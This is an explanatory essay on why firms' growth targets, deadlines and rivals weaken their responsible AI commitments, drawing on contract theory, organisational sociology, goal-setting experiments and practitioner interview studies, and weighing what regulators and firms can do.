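# How pressure inside firms weakens responsible AI commitments, and what regulators can do about it

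## Why a firm's incentives can defeat its own AI commitments

A responsible AI commitment is a firm's stated promise about the fairness, transparency or safety of its AI systems. Companies that train AI models make these promises, as do banks, employers and other businesses that use AI to make decisions about people. Keeping such a promise takes work, such as testing a hiring tool for bias, recording a model's errors, or holding back a product that has failed a safety check. The people responsible for this work often also have targets for growth, speed or revenue that it does not help them meet. Economists and sociologists were studying this conflict in schools, factories and hospitals long before AI firms faced it, and their main explanations apply even when nobody is lying.

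### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Many of the best-known commitments are voluntary. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Apple, made eight promises to the White House. These included attacking their own models to find flaws ("red-teaming") and guarding their model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publicize its security. But the White House had set up no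 monitoring, so outsiders had little besides published evidence to judge by.

A partly different group of 16 firms went further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to the UK government's press release, each would publish a safety framework with its rules for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. In the extreme case, the firms promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the core of these frameworks as "if-then commitments". If a test shows that a model has reached a specified level of dangerous capability, the firm must take a specified step.

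A legal duty can add outside enforcement to a voluntary promise. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. A purely voluntary promise may meet the first condition if the firm publishes enough, but it does not meet the other two, and the firm can change its terms on its own. By contrast, California's SB 53 has since January 2026 required a large frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability available) to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation (Steptoe, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations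 Under the First AI Safety Act*).

Under US consumer law, a company that breaks a public promise to consumers may have deceived them, even if the promise was voluntary. The legal analysis *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* points to cases that the Federal Trade Commission brought against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. This route works best when the promise is still in place when the firm breaks it, but firms do rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of the safety frameworks of seven developers. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and the developers' own accounts of the revisions failed to clearly identify 64% of the material changes. A language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the texts independently, so the exact percentages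 are somewhat uncertain.

### The multitask problem

The standard economic explanation for why a firm might break a promise it meant to keep comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier models of pay had an employer and an employee with a single task, whose effort the employer could not fully see. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the employee several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Pay then affects how employees divide their attention among tasks as well as how hard they work. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' plain-language account of the work behind that year's economics prize, gives the example of teachers. If their salaries depend on pupils' test scores, they may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which matter as much but are harder to score.

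The same thing can happen to fairness testing. Suppose that an employee splits a 40-hour week between delivery (building and shipping the product) and testing the product for fairness. The firm pays b dollars for each hour of delivery and nothing extra for testing. The employee cares about fairness anyway, and values t hours of testing at 60t − t² dollars. The value of the whole week to the employee is then

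b(40 − t) + 60t − t².

One more hour of testing is worth about 60 − 2t dollars to the employee: nearly 60 at the start, 20 after twenty hours, nothing after thirty. It costs b dollars in lost delivery pay. The employee does best to keep testing until the two are equal, which gives

t = (60 − b)/2.

With no delivery bonus, the employee tests for 30 hours. Testing falls to 20 hours at b = 20, 10 hours at b = 40, and none at b = 60. The employee's values, represented by 60t − t², are the same in every case, but a manager looking at the timesheets could easily conclude that the employee had stopped caring.

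The example depends on the employee doing some testing for no extra pay, and Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same assumption about their teachers. This assumption, which hardly matters in a model with one task, is very important when there are several, because a bonus for one task drives out unpaid effort on the others.

When the delivery rate b is 60, the firm can restore 10 hours of testing either by paying an extra 20 dollars for each hour of it or by cutting the delivery rate to 40. The two have the same effect because only the gap between the delivery and testing rates affects the choice. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards for whatever competes with it.

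However, paying for testing works only for testing that the firm can measure. Suppose some testing consists of running standard checks, which a manager can count, and the rest consists of looking for harms that no standard check covers, which a manager cannot count. The employee values both equally, and at b = 40 does 10 hours of testing in some mixture of the two. If the firm then pays an extra 20 dollars an hour for standard checks, total testing doubles to 20 hours, all of it standard checks. The firm's records would show a clear improvement, even though the employee has stopped looking for harms that the standard checks miss.

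The delivery rate that makes the firm and employee jointly best off equals the value to the firm of an hour of delivery minus the value of the hour of testing it displaces. If those hours are worth 80 and 50 dollars, the best rate is 30 dollars. If they are worth the same, the best rate is zero and the firm should simply pay a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a home-repair contractor. When an essential part of the job can't be measured, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even though the firm could measure and reward the rest.

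A firm whose staff have stopped testing its AI tools may be in either of two situations, which look much alike from outside. The firm may value the testing but have set its bonuses badly, in which case it has its own reason to fix them. Or the testing may be worth little to the firm, because the harm from a biased tool falls on job applicants or borrowers. In that case, the high bonus is not a mistake from the firm's point of view, and the firm has no such reason to change it.

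Experimental evidence also supports the model, within limits. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered output bonuses to 126 workers at five Chinese firms that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers could not tell which worker had made a defective unit, but inspectors hired by the researchers secretly could. The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. In the journal version (2018), they report that the loss of quality was statistically significant only among workers on a flat base wage; workers already on piece rates had less room to respond to the bonus.

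Earlier tests of the theory had given mixed results. Hong and colleagues think this is because the employer in most of them could see the quality of the work, even if it did not pay for quality. When two of the same researchers ran an output bonus in one of these factories on tasks with visible quality, they found no trade-off. Software engineering is quite different from clock assembly, but there too the danger is greatest where nobody can trace poor work to the person who did it.

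### Decoupling and proxy metrics

The employer described so far wants to see the neglected work but cannot. An organisation might also prefer not to look. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and programmes because outsiders expect them to, and that these structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. Eventually they get in the way of the work, and close inspection would only produce "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So the organisation keeps its goals vague, inspects lightly and lets staff sort things out informally. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore their cure rates.

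This gap between the policy a firm announces and what its staff do day to day is called decoupling. It need not be fraud. Meyer and Rowan thought that the people involved mostly act in good faith, and that their good faith keeps the arrangement going. Decoupling also worsens the multitask problem, because an organisation that avoids inspecting a task leaves it unmeasured, and staff put less effort into unmeasured tasks when the firm pays for something else.

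Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, applied the idea to technology companies, drawing on 25 interviews, mostly with people who work on AI ethics. They distinguish two gaps. One is between policy and practice, such as when a firm requires a fairness review but its teams skip it. The other is between means and ends, such as when teams complete every review but no product ever changes. Ali and colleagues expect AI ethics to be prone to the second gap because its results are hard to measure. An inspector who only checks for completed forms would find skipped reviews but not reviews that have no effect.

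Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks offers a small test of the decoupling theory. Developers' accounts of their changes failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened or removed commitments, against 52% of the strengthened ones. Decoupling would produce this gap because it makes retreats harder to see. A more innocent explanation is that large organisations are compartmentalised and whoever writes the summary does not know about every edit, but that would hide improvements about as often as retreats. Ordinary public relations would also produce the gap, so the result is stronger evidence against the innocent explanation than for decoupling.

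Many of the things firms measure are proxy metrics, numbers such as clicks or user ratings that stand in for what a firm says it values. A company cannot easily pay its staff for making users' lives better, so it pays them for increasing the time users spend on its app. The two may move together well enough until staff start trying to raise the number. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. Such cheating is easy to condemn, but more often people raise the number through honest effort without improving what it stands for.

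Ali and colleagues describe technology firms that organise whole teams around a few headline numbers, known as "North Star" metrics. An AI firm can also train its system to raise such a number. The system will then come to favour whatever gets clicks or good ratings, even if no employee decides that it should.

### Targets, deadlines and rivals

A commitment can come under pressure from targets set for staff, launch deadlines, or rival firms. These pressures work differently, though people tend to call them all "commercial pressure".

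A target changes what an hour of work is worth to the person doing it. In the example, b represents this change. It need not be cash, since a job promotion that depends on a metric has the same effect. How a firm words the target may also matter. Psychologists distinguish promotion-focused goals, which a firm frames as achieving growth or success, from prevention-focused goals, which it frames as avoiding loss or maintaining a standard.

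A deadline can prevent an employee from choosing to do more testing. If Friday's launch needs 35 hours of delivery work in a 40-hour week, at most 5 hours are left for testing, even if the employee values it or would earn a bonus for it. Making more time for testing requires a later launch, more staff or a smaller product. Some deadlines come from customers or contracts, but firms also set their own. Ali and colleagues report that company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations.

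Rivals put pressure on the firm as a whole. A chief executive who would willingly allow 20 hours of testing has to consider a competitor that allows none and launches a month sooner. Rost makes this point about AI developers, whose voluntary standards are harder to maintain when a competitor's are weaker. Employees may never notice the rival, only a higher target or an earlier launch date. A firm can lower its own targets and move many of its deadlines, but it cannot by itself change what its competitors do. It may also exaggerate the threat from them when it wants a reason to drop a promise.

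The possible countermeasures work in different ways. Some laws hold frontier developers to their own safety frameworks. Others require a bias audit, which tests whether an automated tool selects or scores groups of people at different rates. Reforms to auditor independence aim to stop an auditor's appointment and pay from depending on the firm being audited. An explanation duty requires a firm to tell a person the reasons for an automated decision. Incentive redesign changes goals, pay or penalties within the firm so that the person deciding whether to keep a commitment is no longer worse off for keeping it.

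## Experiments on growth goals and ethical trade-offs

In the multitask model, a delivery bonus reduces fairness testing without changing the employee's values. But the wording of a firm's goals may change those values too. In *Preventing promotion-focused goals*, Kirshner and Lawson (2025) ran four experiments in which people making decisions for an imaginary firm weighed an AI system's performance against its fairness or explainability (how well people can understand its reasons for a decision). Some participants read that the firm was striving to lead its market, and others that it was maintaining its standing. Those who read about the ambitious firm were more willing to sacrifice fairness and explainability.

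### Regulatory focus and wrongdoing for the firm

Kirshner and Lawson start from regulatory focus theory, which the psychologist E. Tory Higgins developed in the 1990s. "Regulatory" refers here to how people regulate their own behaviour, not to law. Someone with a promotion focus cares most about advancement, growth and accomplishment, while someone with a prevention focus cares most about safety, security and responsibility. They may pursue the same goal in different ways. In an example from Crowe and Higgins's *Regulatory Focus and Strategic Inclinations* (1997), a student who wants a good grade on a quiz can study hard at the library the day before, which the theory links to a promotion focus, or turn down an invitation to go out drinking that night, which it links to a prevention focus.

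Crowe and Higgins argue that people with a promotion focus mainly try not to miss an opportunity, while people with a prevention focus mainly try not to do something wrong. For an AI product, missing an opportunity means holding back a useful system, and doing something wrong means launching a harmful one. This difference does not imply that prevention-focused people are more honest or more caring.

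A focus can be a lasting trait, but a few words can also induce one. Crowe and Higgins told some students that if they did well on a set of exercises, they would get to do a task they liked. They told others that as long as they didn't do poorly, they wouldn't have to do a task they disliked. The firm descriptions in Kirshner and Lawson's experiments induce a focus in much the same way.

Kirshner and Lawson also draw on research into unethical pro-organisational behaviour, which is wrongdoing meant to help one's employer. Hiding a product's defects to protect the firm's revenue fits the definition, but padding an expenses claim does not, because the firm loses money. Skipping the bias check on a hiring tool to beat a rival to market may also fit, though managers often don't know whether an AI tool will harm anyone. Mchugh, Duane and Aamodt (2026), in *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational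 Behavior (UPOB)*, note that development teams must decide how to proceed before they know enough to estimate how likely the outcomes are. This uncertainty makes it easy for a manager to assume that the tool will do no harm.

### The four studies

UNSW Business School's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation*, an article from the researchers' own university, quotes the two descriptions. Both firms sold goods online and ran digital marketing. The promotion-focused firm was "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms" in its field, while the prevention-focused firm was "maintaining its position as a well-regarded firm".

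In Study 1A, the promotion-focused goal significantly lowered the value that participants placed on fairness. For example, they thought it less important that the firm's AI system be inclusive and not discriminate unfairly. In Study 1B, the goal had the same effect on the value placed on explainability. Kirshner and Lawson report that these lower values mediated the goal's effect on participants' decisions in both studies, meaning that the goal led people to care less about fairness or explainability, and those who cared less were more willing to compromise.

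As a made-up example, suppose the growth goal lowers a participant's fairness rating by one point, and each lost point goes with a half-point rise in willingness to launch a flawed system. Then half a point of the goal's effect on willingness runs through fairness. But researchers control only which goal a participant reads about, not how the participant rates fairness. Someone who has already decided to launch might lower the rating to match the decision, and the statistics would look much the same.

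Study 2A tested the mechanism further with a moderation-of-process design, in which researchers manipulate the supposed mechanism instead of only measuring it. If growth goals work by making people care less about fairness, the goals should have less effect when something else keeps people caring about it. Kirshner and Lawson report that the results supported their account. This is better evidence than the mediation analyses, although participants may be able to infer from an intervention meant to change their values which answer the researchers expect.

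Study 2B reversed the order and tested whether a compromise changes people's values afterwards. The researchers drew on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs or goals, and often change one to fit the other. A manager whose firm aims to avoid failures feels this conflict after launching an unfair system, and may resolve it by insisting more firmly on fairness next time. A manager whose firm aims to grow feels less conflict, since the launch served the goal. Kirshner and Lawson found that unethical decisions led to weaker responsible AI values in promotion-focused firms, and they describe a feedback loop in which one compromise makes the next more likely.

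Such a loop need not make standards collapse. If a first compromise lowers someone's standards by 10 points, and the further compromises it leads to lower them by another 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total fall approaches a limit of 20 points. Standards would collapse only if each round did at least as much damage as the one before. Finding out which happens in a firm would require following the same people through many decisions.

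Kirshner and Lawson's abstract and the university's article give the direction of these effects but not their size. The article reports over 400 participants in total, or roughly 100 per study. If a study divided 100 people equally between the two descriptions, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.56 standard deviations, and would usually miss a difference half that size. When experiments of this size find a significant difference, they tend to overestimate it.

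The two descriptions also differ in more than regulatory focus. One firm wants to be among the largest, while the other is already "well-regarded", so it has a reputation to protect. Participants may have been reacting to size or reputation instead of to promotion and prevention. The comparison also can't show whether the growth goal lowered people's standards or the maintenance goal raised them. A firm with no strong goal of either kind therefore would not know whether to drop any growth goal it has or add a maintenance goal.

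The scenario also differs greatly from a real product launch. The participants were not executives responsible for a product, and the firm was imaginary, so it could not promote them if the product succeeded or be sued if it failed. Some may simply have inferred what a firm with those ambitions would want. The result would still matter in that case, because real employees also use their employer's announced goals to infer what it wants.

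### Earlier evidence on promotion focus and dishonesty

Before Kirshner and Lawson, *Bringing ethics into focus* (Gino and Margolis, 2011) had also linked promotion focus with wrongdoing. It reported laboratory studies in which people with an induced promotion focus behaved more dishonestly, apparently because they were more willing to take risks. The paper is now hard to rely on. Margolis told Many Co-Authors (2023), a project in which Francesca Gino's collaborators record where their data came from, that Gino was involved in collecting the data for every study in the paper. Margolis did not have the data needed to reproduce the results.

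Gino's wider record is in dispute. Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 4)*, presented evidence that someone had altered the ratings in a different paper, a 2020 study of how promotion and prevention focus affect people's feelings about professional networking. When they analysed participants' written responses instead of the ratings, the reported difference between the two groups reversed. The journal has since retracted the paper. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, and a federal judge dismissed her claims against the university in November 2026. Gino denies the allegations, and the judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026: *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026: *Former HBS Professor Francesca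 Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

Other researchers have found links in the same direction, but with weaker methods. In *The Effect of Regulatory Focus on Ethical Decision Making*, Gordon, Chimeli and Taylor-Bianco (2022) asked students and employed adults how likely they were to commit various unethical acts. More promotion-focused respondents said they were more likely to do so, but this only correlates a personality trait with what people say they would do. In *Regulatory focus and (un)ethical behavior within an organization*, Cornwell and Korenman (2021) observed that research on the subject had mostly dealt with judgments or single acts in the laboratory and had rarely examined long-term conduct. The earlier literature therefore provides little support for Kirshner and Lawson's experiments.

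### Missed goals and false reports

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), an experiment unrelated to AI, provides better evidence about what people do under a goal. In each of seven rounds, 154 undergraduates had one minute to make as many words as they could from seven letters. One group was told to do its best. A second had a goal of nine words a round, a number reached in only about a tenth of rounds in a pilot study. Participants in a third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

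Participants then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, and the experimenters left the room, so lying seemed unlikely to be detected. But each participant's last set of letters was unique, which let the researchers match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning anyone's name.

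| Instructions | Participants | Overstated at least once | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal of nine words | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal of nine words, with $2 for each success | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

In the two groups with goals, participants overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them. Careless counting can't easily explain this, because it should produce both errors equally often. These participants also lied mostly when they had come close to the goal. They had made an average of 7.5 words in the rounds they overstated, compared with 5 in the rounds they honestly reported as failures. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that a near miss is more painful to admit.

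The unpaid goal is the condition most relevant to firms, because it suggests that a target can encourage lying even when no bonus depends on it. However, this result is fragile. The difference in the share who overstated was just significant (p = 0.048) on a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and the more common two-sided test would give about 0.10. The paid group did not lie significantly more than the unpaid one. The goals also did not clearly improve performance. The paper's suggested explanation is that the one-minute limit left little room for extra effort to help.

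Most participants in every group reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues expect goals to do less harm where others can see a person's results. In *Immoral goals*, a later review, Ordóñez and Welsh suggest that goals can also make people less aware that a choice is a moral one and more willing to take risks. But they chose to focus on studies that found harm, so managers can't use the review to estimate how often goals are harmless.

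### Engineers building a real model

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 machine learning engineers build an AI system, which neither earlier set of participants had to do. Most of the engineers were attending a bootcamp at a large research university, and 60 were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information found on a job application, and applied it to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

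A control group received training data that was unrepresentative in a realistic way, and a second group received representative data. A third group received the unrepresentative data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased. The last group received both of these and a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples. To test for discrimination, the researchers also asked for predictions about pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

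The flawed data was the main cause of biased predictions. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and the group given the guide wrote worse programs than the group given only the reminder. Women, members of minorities and people who scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote programs that were no less biased than anyone else's.

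These findings complicate the view that growth goals produce unfair systems by making people care less about fairness. An engineer who cares a great deal about fairness may still build a biased system if the data are bad and the engineer doesn't know how to correct them. Changing attitudes would then do little unless the firm also paid for better data and practical training. Better data and motivation can reinforce each other, since engineers with better data worked longer hours and responded more to incentives. Cowgill and colleagues attribute a third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort.

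However, the experiment did not pit growth against fairness. According to Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's 2019 registration of the trial, students had to reach a minimum accuracy to pass and could earn extra credit for exceeding it, with both the minimum and the credit varying at random. Freelancers competed for prizes. The researchers measured accuracy on a representative population, so a program that underrated women scored lower. Firms often lack this incentive to be fair. A firm that earns its revenue from customers its data describe well may lose little when its system fails everyone else.

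### Prevention-focused goals as a remedy

Kirshner and Lawson recommend that firms create "prevention-focused goals and mindsets" for the business units that design and develop AI. An AI team could aim to release no system that treats groups of applicants unfairly, rather than to lead the market in automated hiring. Trying this would cost firms very little, but Kirshner and Lawson did not test it in a firm, and the recommendation goes beyond their experimental evidence.

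The experiments varied the goal of the whole firm, but the remedy would change the goals of only one part of it. An AI team told to prevent failures may still report to an executive whose goal is growth, and may depend on a sales department that has promised customers a launch date. The scenarios don't show which goal would prevail. If the team's bonuses still rewarded speed, its members would also have a financial incentive that competed with their new goal.

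A firm that sets a prevention goal also needs to specify which loss the team should prevent. "Do not fall behind our rivals" is about avoiding a loss, but it could push a team to launch early just as strongly as a goal of market leadership. A firm could reword all its growth targets as losses to avoid without changing its products.

Even a well-chosen prevention goal has drawbacks. The UNSW Business School article reports that participants with prevention-focused goals were more likely to delay an AI system to deal with ethical problems, despite competitive pressure. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the system. Suppose a fraud-detection tool would save customers $1 million a month, and a two-month review has a one-in-ten chance of catching a flaw that would cost them $30 million. The review is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $3 million, while the delay costs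 customers $2 million. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected saving falls to $1.5 million and customers are better off with an immediate launch. A team held accountable only for failures has reason to do the review in both cases.

Prevention goals might also make people worse at the difficult part of the work. In Crowe and Higgins's experiment, 54% of students with a prevention focus gave up on the hardest of a set of hidden-figure puzzles, against 35% of those with a promotion focus, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The prevention group also found fewer answers to an anagram that followed an unsolvable one. Looking for an unexpected harm in an AI system also takes persistence and many different guesses. A firm might do better to give its testers a promotion-focused goal, such as finding as many serious flaws as possible, and keep the prevention-focused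 goal for whoever approves the launch.

Finally, people can miss a prevention goal too. If a team must keep the gap in error rates between two groups below 5% and measures it at 5.2%, it has narrowly missed its goal, much like a student with eight words. Schweitzer and colleagues recommend particular vigilance when employees are close to a goal or a deadline. A firm could test the remedy by randomly assigning prevention-focused goals to some of its AI teams, leaving the others as they were, and comparing the flaws and delays in their products a year later. Someone outside the teams would need to do the measuring.

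## What people who work on responsible AI report

Kirshner and Lawson's participants made decisions for an imaginary firm, but researchers have also questioned many people who do responsible AI work in real ones. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), by Deng, Balayn and colleagues, brings together 161 of these studies. Most of these studies describe a conflict like the one in the multitask model, in which staff want to test a system for bias or record its errors but their firm prioritizes building and shipping the product. Practitioners also report that bad publicity, customer demand and, above all, regulation have persuaded firms to pay for this work.

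### A review of 161 studies

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise studied people who work on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in several fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The papers date from 2019 to August 2025.

More than 120 people who work on responsible AI say that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff, particularly designers and policy specialists, and companies tend to assign engineers to core model development first. Product teams usually set the timetable and budget, which can leave time for only a superficial check for bias. Some practitioners burn out because they take on work far outside their roles. Others see how little support responsible AI work gets and choose a different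 job.

Practitioners worry that under these conditions their work will become box-ticking. Someone may fill in a model's documentation only because it is required, without thinking about what could go wrong. Start-ups have even less time and staff for the work. Their employees often recognise that they should assess a model for bias, but they are trying to keep the company in business and rarely have a dedicated team to help.

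In the earlier studies, fairness testing was often one enthusiast's project or a hurried response to a public incident. Studies since 2023 describe established testing procedures and specialist jobs, and at some firms good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. But the complaint about priorities appears in both the 2019 and 2025 papers, so hiring specialists has not ended it.

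Incentives are only part of the problem. More than 120 papers report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the training to do it well. This fits Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, in which most engineers did not follow a technical guide to reducing bias. Incentives also affect training, though, since a firm that gives the work low priority is unlikely to spend much on training people to do it.

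The figure of 120 papers counts those that mention a problem, whether one interviewee raised it or all of them did, so it does not show that three quarters of firms neglect responsible AI. Interviewees will also name obstacles when researchers ask about them. Two thirds of the papers used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two used controlled experiments. This many similar accounts from different companies make it very likely that the problem is common, but they cannot show how much a particular bonus or deadline reduces testing.

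The samples are also mostly Western. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, and the review gives two incompatible figures for the share of papers with US participants, about 80% and 38%. Most papers study older predictive systems rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed. Employees of a large AI company might be inclined to go easy on the industry, so the main finding is more credible because it is unflattering to companies like Microsoft. The account of progress deserves more caution because it relies heavily on employees' descriptions of their own employers.

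### How the pressure reaches individual staff

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Most saw a mismatch between their organisation's mission statement and the incentives of its people and teams. They commonly had to show that their work generated revenue. Those on product teams often had to describe its value using proxy metrics such as clicks or new users, which could fail to capture its purpose at all.

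Eleven of the 26 interviewees volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official jobs. One interviewee said many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model it was about to deploy. These volunteers resemble the employee in the multitask example who tests for 30 hours without extra pay. A firm that relies on them may not notice how much they do until a stronger delivery target leaves them no time for it.

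Employees can also suffer for what they find. Ali and colleagues describe ethics staff who had to persuade product teams to make changes they had no authority to require. One, whom they call Dave, had started his former company's AI ethics programme. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem around the time of a launch, and would then have to become a whistleblower without protection. Participants said colleagues from marginalised backgrounds were more likely to face this kind of pressure.

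An employee in Dave's position has a reason not to look for problems, because reporting them can get the employee into trouble. Paying for each hour of testing would not remove that reason, so the firm would also need to make it safe to report an unwelcome result.

Frequent reorganisations make the work of ethics staff even harder. Those without formal authority depend on personal relationships with engineers and managers, which a reorganisation can break up. One intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three bosses in three months.

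The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. People with the worst experiences may have been the most eager to talk or the most afraid to, so it is hard to know which way the refusals bias the results.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). These professionals had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. A team can usually measure bias without disrupting a launch, but fixing it may mean delaying the product or removing a feature that the sales staff want. One scientist, who joined a major project three months before its release, said the message was "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures,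 so this is a clear case of decoupling.

In a smaller study, the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners about bias in AI systems. They blamed historical inequities and exclusionary design assumptions, but also organisations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. Nine interviews are too few to show much about how common such priorities are, but they suggest that the problems practitioners described to Rakova and colleagues in 2019 persist.

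### What product managers say

Engineers and ethics staff often say that product managers, who set a product team's priorities, decide whether ethics work happens. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs who used generative AI at work or built it into products.

The interviewees tended to think that the important decisions belonged to senior management or to specialist teams. One said, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". If engineers leave a decision to the product manager and the product manager leaves it to someone higher up, nobody may end up making it. The interviewees also knew what their firms rewarded, and one said promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff".

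In the survey, 47% said they had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, but only 14% had done adversarial testing, or red-teaming. A fifth had taken none of the eight listed measures. When Smith and colleagues asked about obstacles, 77% chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, about twice the 37% who chose a lack of incentives. Respondents could choose several answers, and some contradicted themselves. Since 27% said they faced no obstacles, at least 4% must have chosen both that answer and lack of clarity. Even so, a manager with an incentive to act may do nothing because the firm has never said what to do.

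Smith and colleagues then used logistic regression, a method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, to see which workplace conditions were associated with which measures. They adjusted for firm size and industry.

| Condition reported by the respondent | Odds ratios across the eight measures |
|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 to 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (data privacy) to 7.06 (training) |
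| Generative AI policy | 2.20 (audits) to 14.44 (adversarial testing) |
| Clear incentives | Significant for six measures, but not for data privacy or transparency |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 5% of people at firms without a generative AI policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. An odds ratio of 14.44 would give people at firms with a policy odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%. They would therefore be between eight and nine times as likely to do the testing, not the 14 times stated in the paper's abstract.

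The difference matters even more for common practices. If 40% of people without the relevant condition protect data privacy, an odds ratio of 1.83 implies that 55% of people with it do, making them less than 1.4 times as likely.

The largest odds ratio is in one respect the least certain, because only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done adversarial testing. If a few of them had answered differently, the estimate could change considerably.

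None of these figures shows that adopting a policy would cause more testing. A strict regulator might lead a bank both to write a policy and to test its systems. A firm might also write a policy because its tests revealed a problem. Even if neither happened, policies and testing could appear linked because someone who tests AI systems is more likely than a colleague in marketing to know that a policy exists, and nearly a quarter of the respondents worked in product marketing. Smith and colleagues suggest that firms may introduce some of these conditions and measures together as parts of one strategy.

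The result for incentives, at least, fits the multitask model. Clear incentives were associated with measures that take substantial effort, such as audits and bias testing, but had no significant link to two measures that an employee can take with little effort. People who aren't rewarded for the work may still do the parts that hardly slow down delivery. But the survey relied on respondents' accounts of themselves and their employers, and Google funded the research.

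### What persuades a firm to pay

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) asked 16 practitioners at 13 companies what had led firms to put more resources into responsible AI. All of them mentioned bad publicity. Several found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready for meetings. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also raised the prospect of bad publicity by asking colleagues "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" ProPublica is an American investigative newsroom.

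Fear of the press can also make a firm more secretive. One of the 16 practitioners said their company did responsible AI work but avoided talking about it, or doing anything visible, in case journalists criticised the attempt. Ethics staff gain influence from a crisis only temporarily, although they can sometimes make it last. An engineer in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had built a tool to identify sensitive content during high-risk periods such as elections, and the tool led to a broader project.

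Customers also put pressure on firms. Deng and colleagues report that work on explaining AI decisions gained support at some companies once customers showed they wanted it. It is easier to argue for this work when a current sale depends on it than when the benefit is to the firm's long-term reputation. However, the people a system might harm are often not the customers. For example, employers buy hiring software, so rejected applicants can't put pressure on the vendor by refusing to buy it.

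Some ethics staff avoid the language of ethics. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study rarely said "fairness" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed also did this, and some sincerely believed that a fair product and a good product were the same thing.

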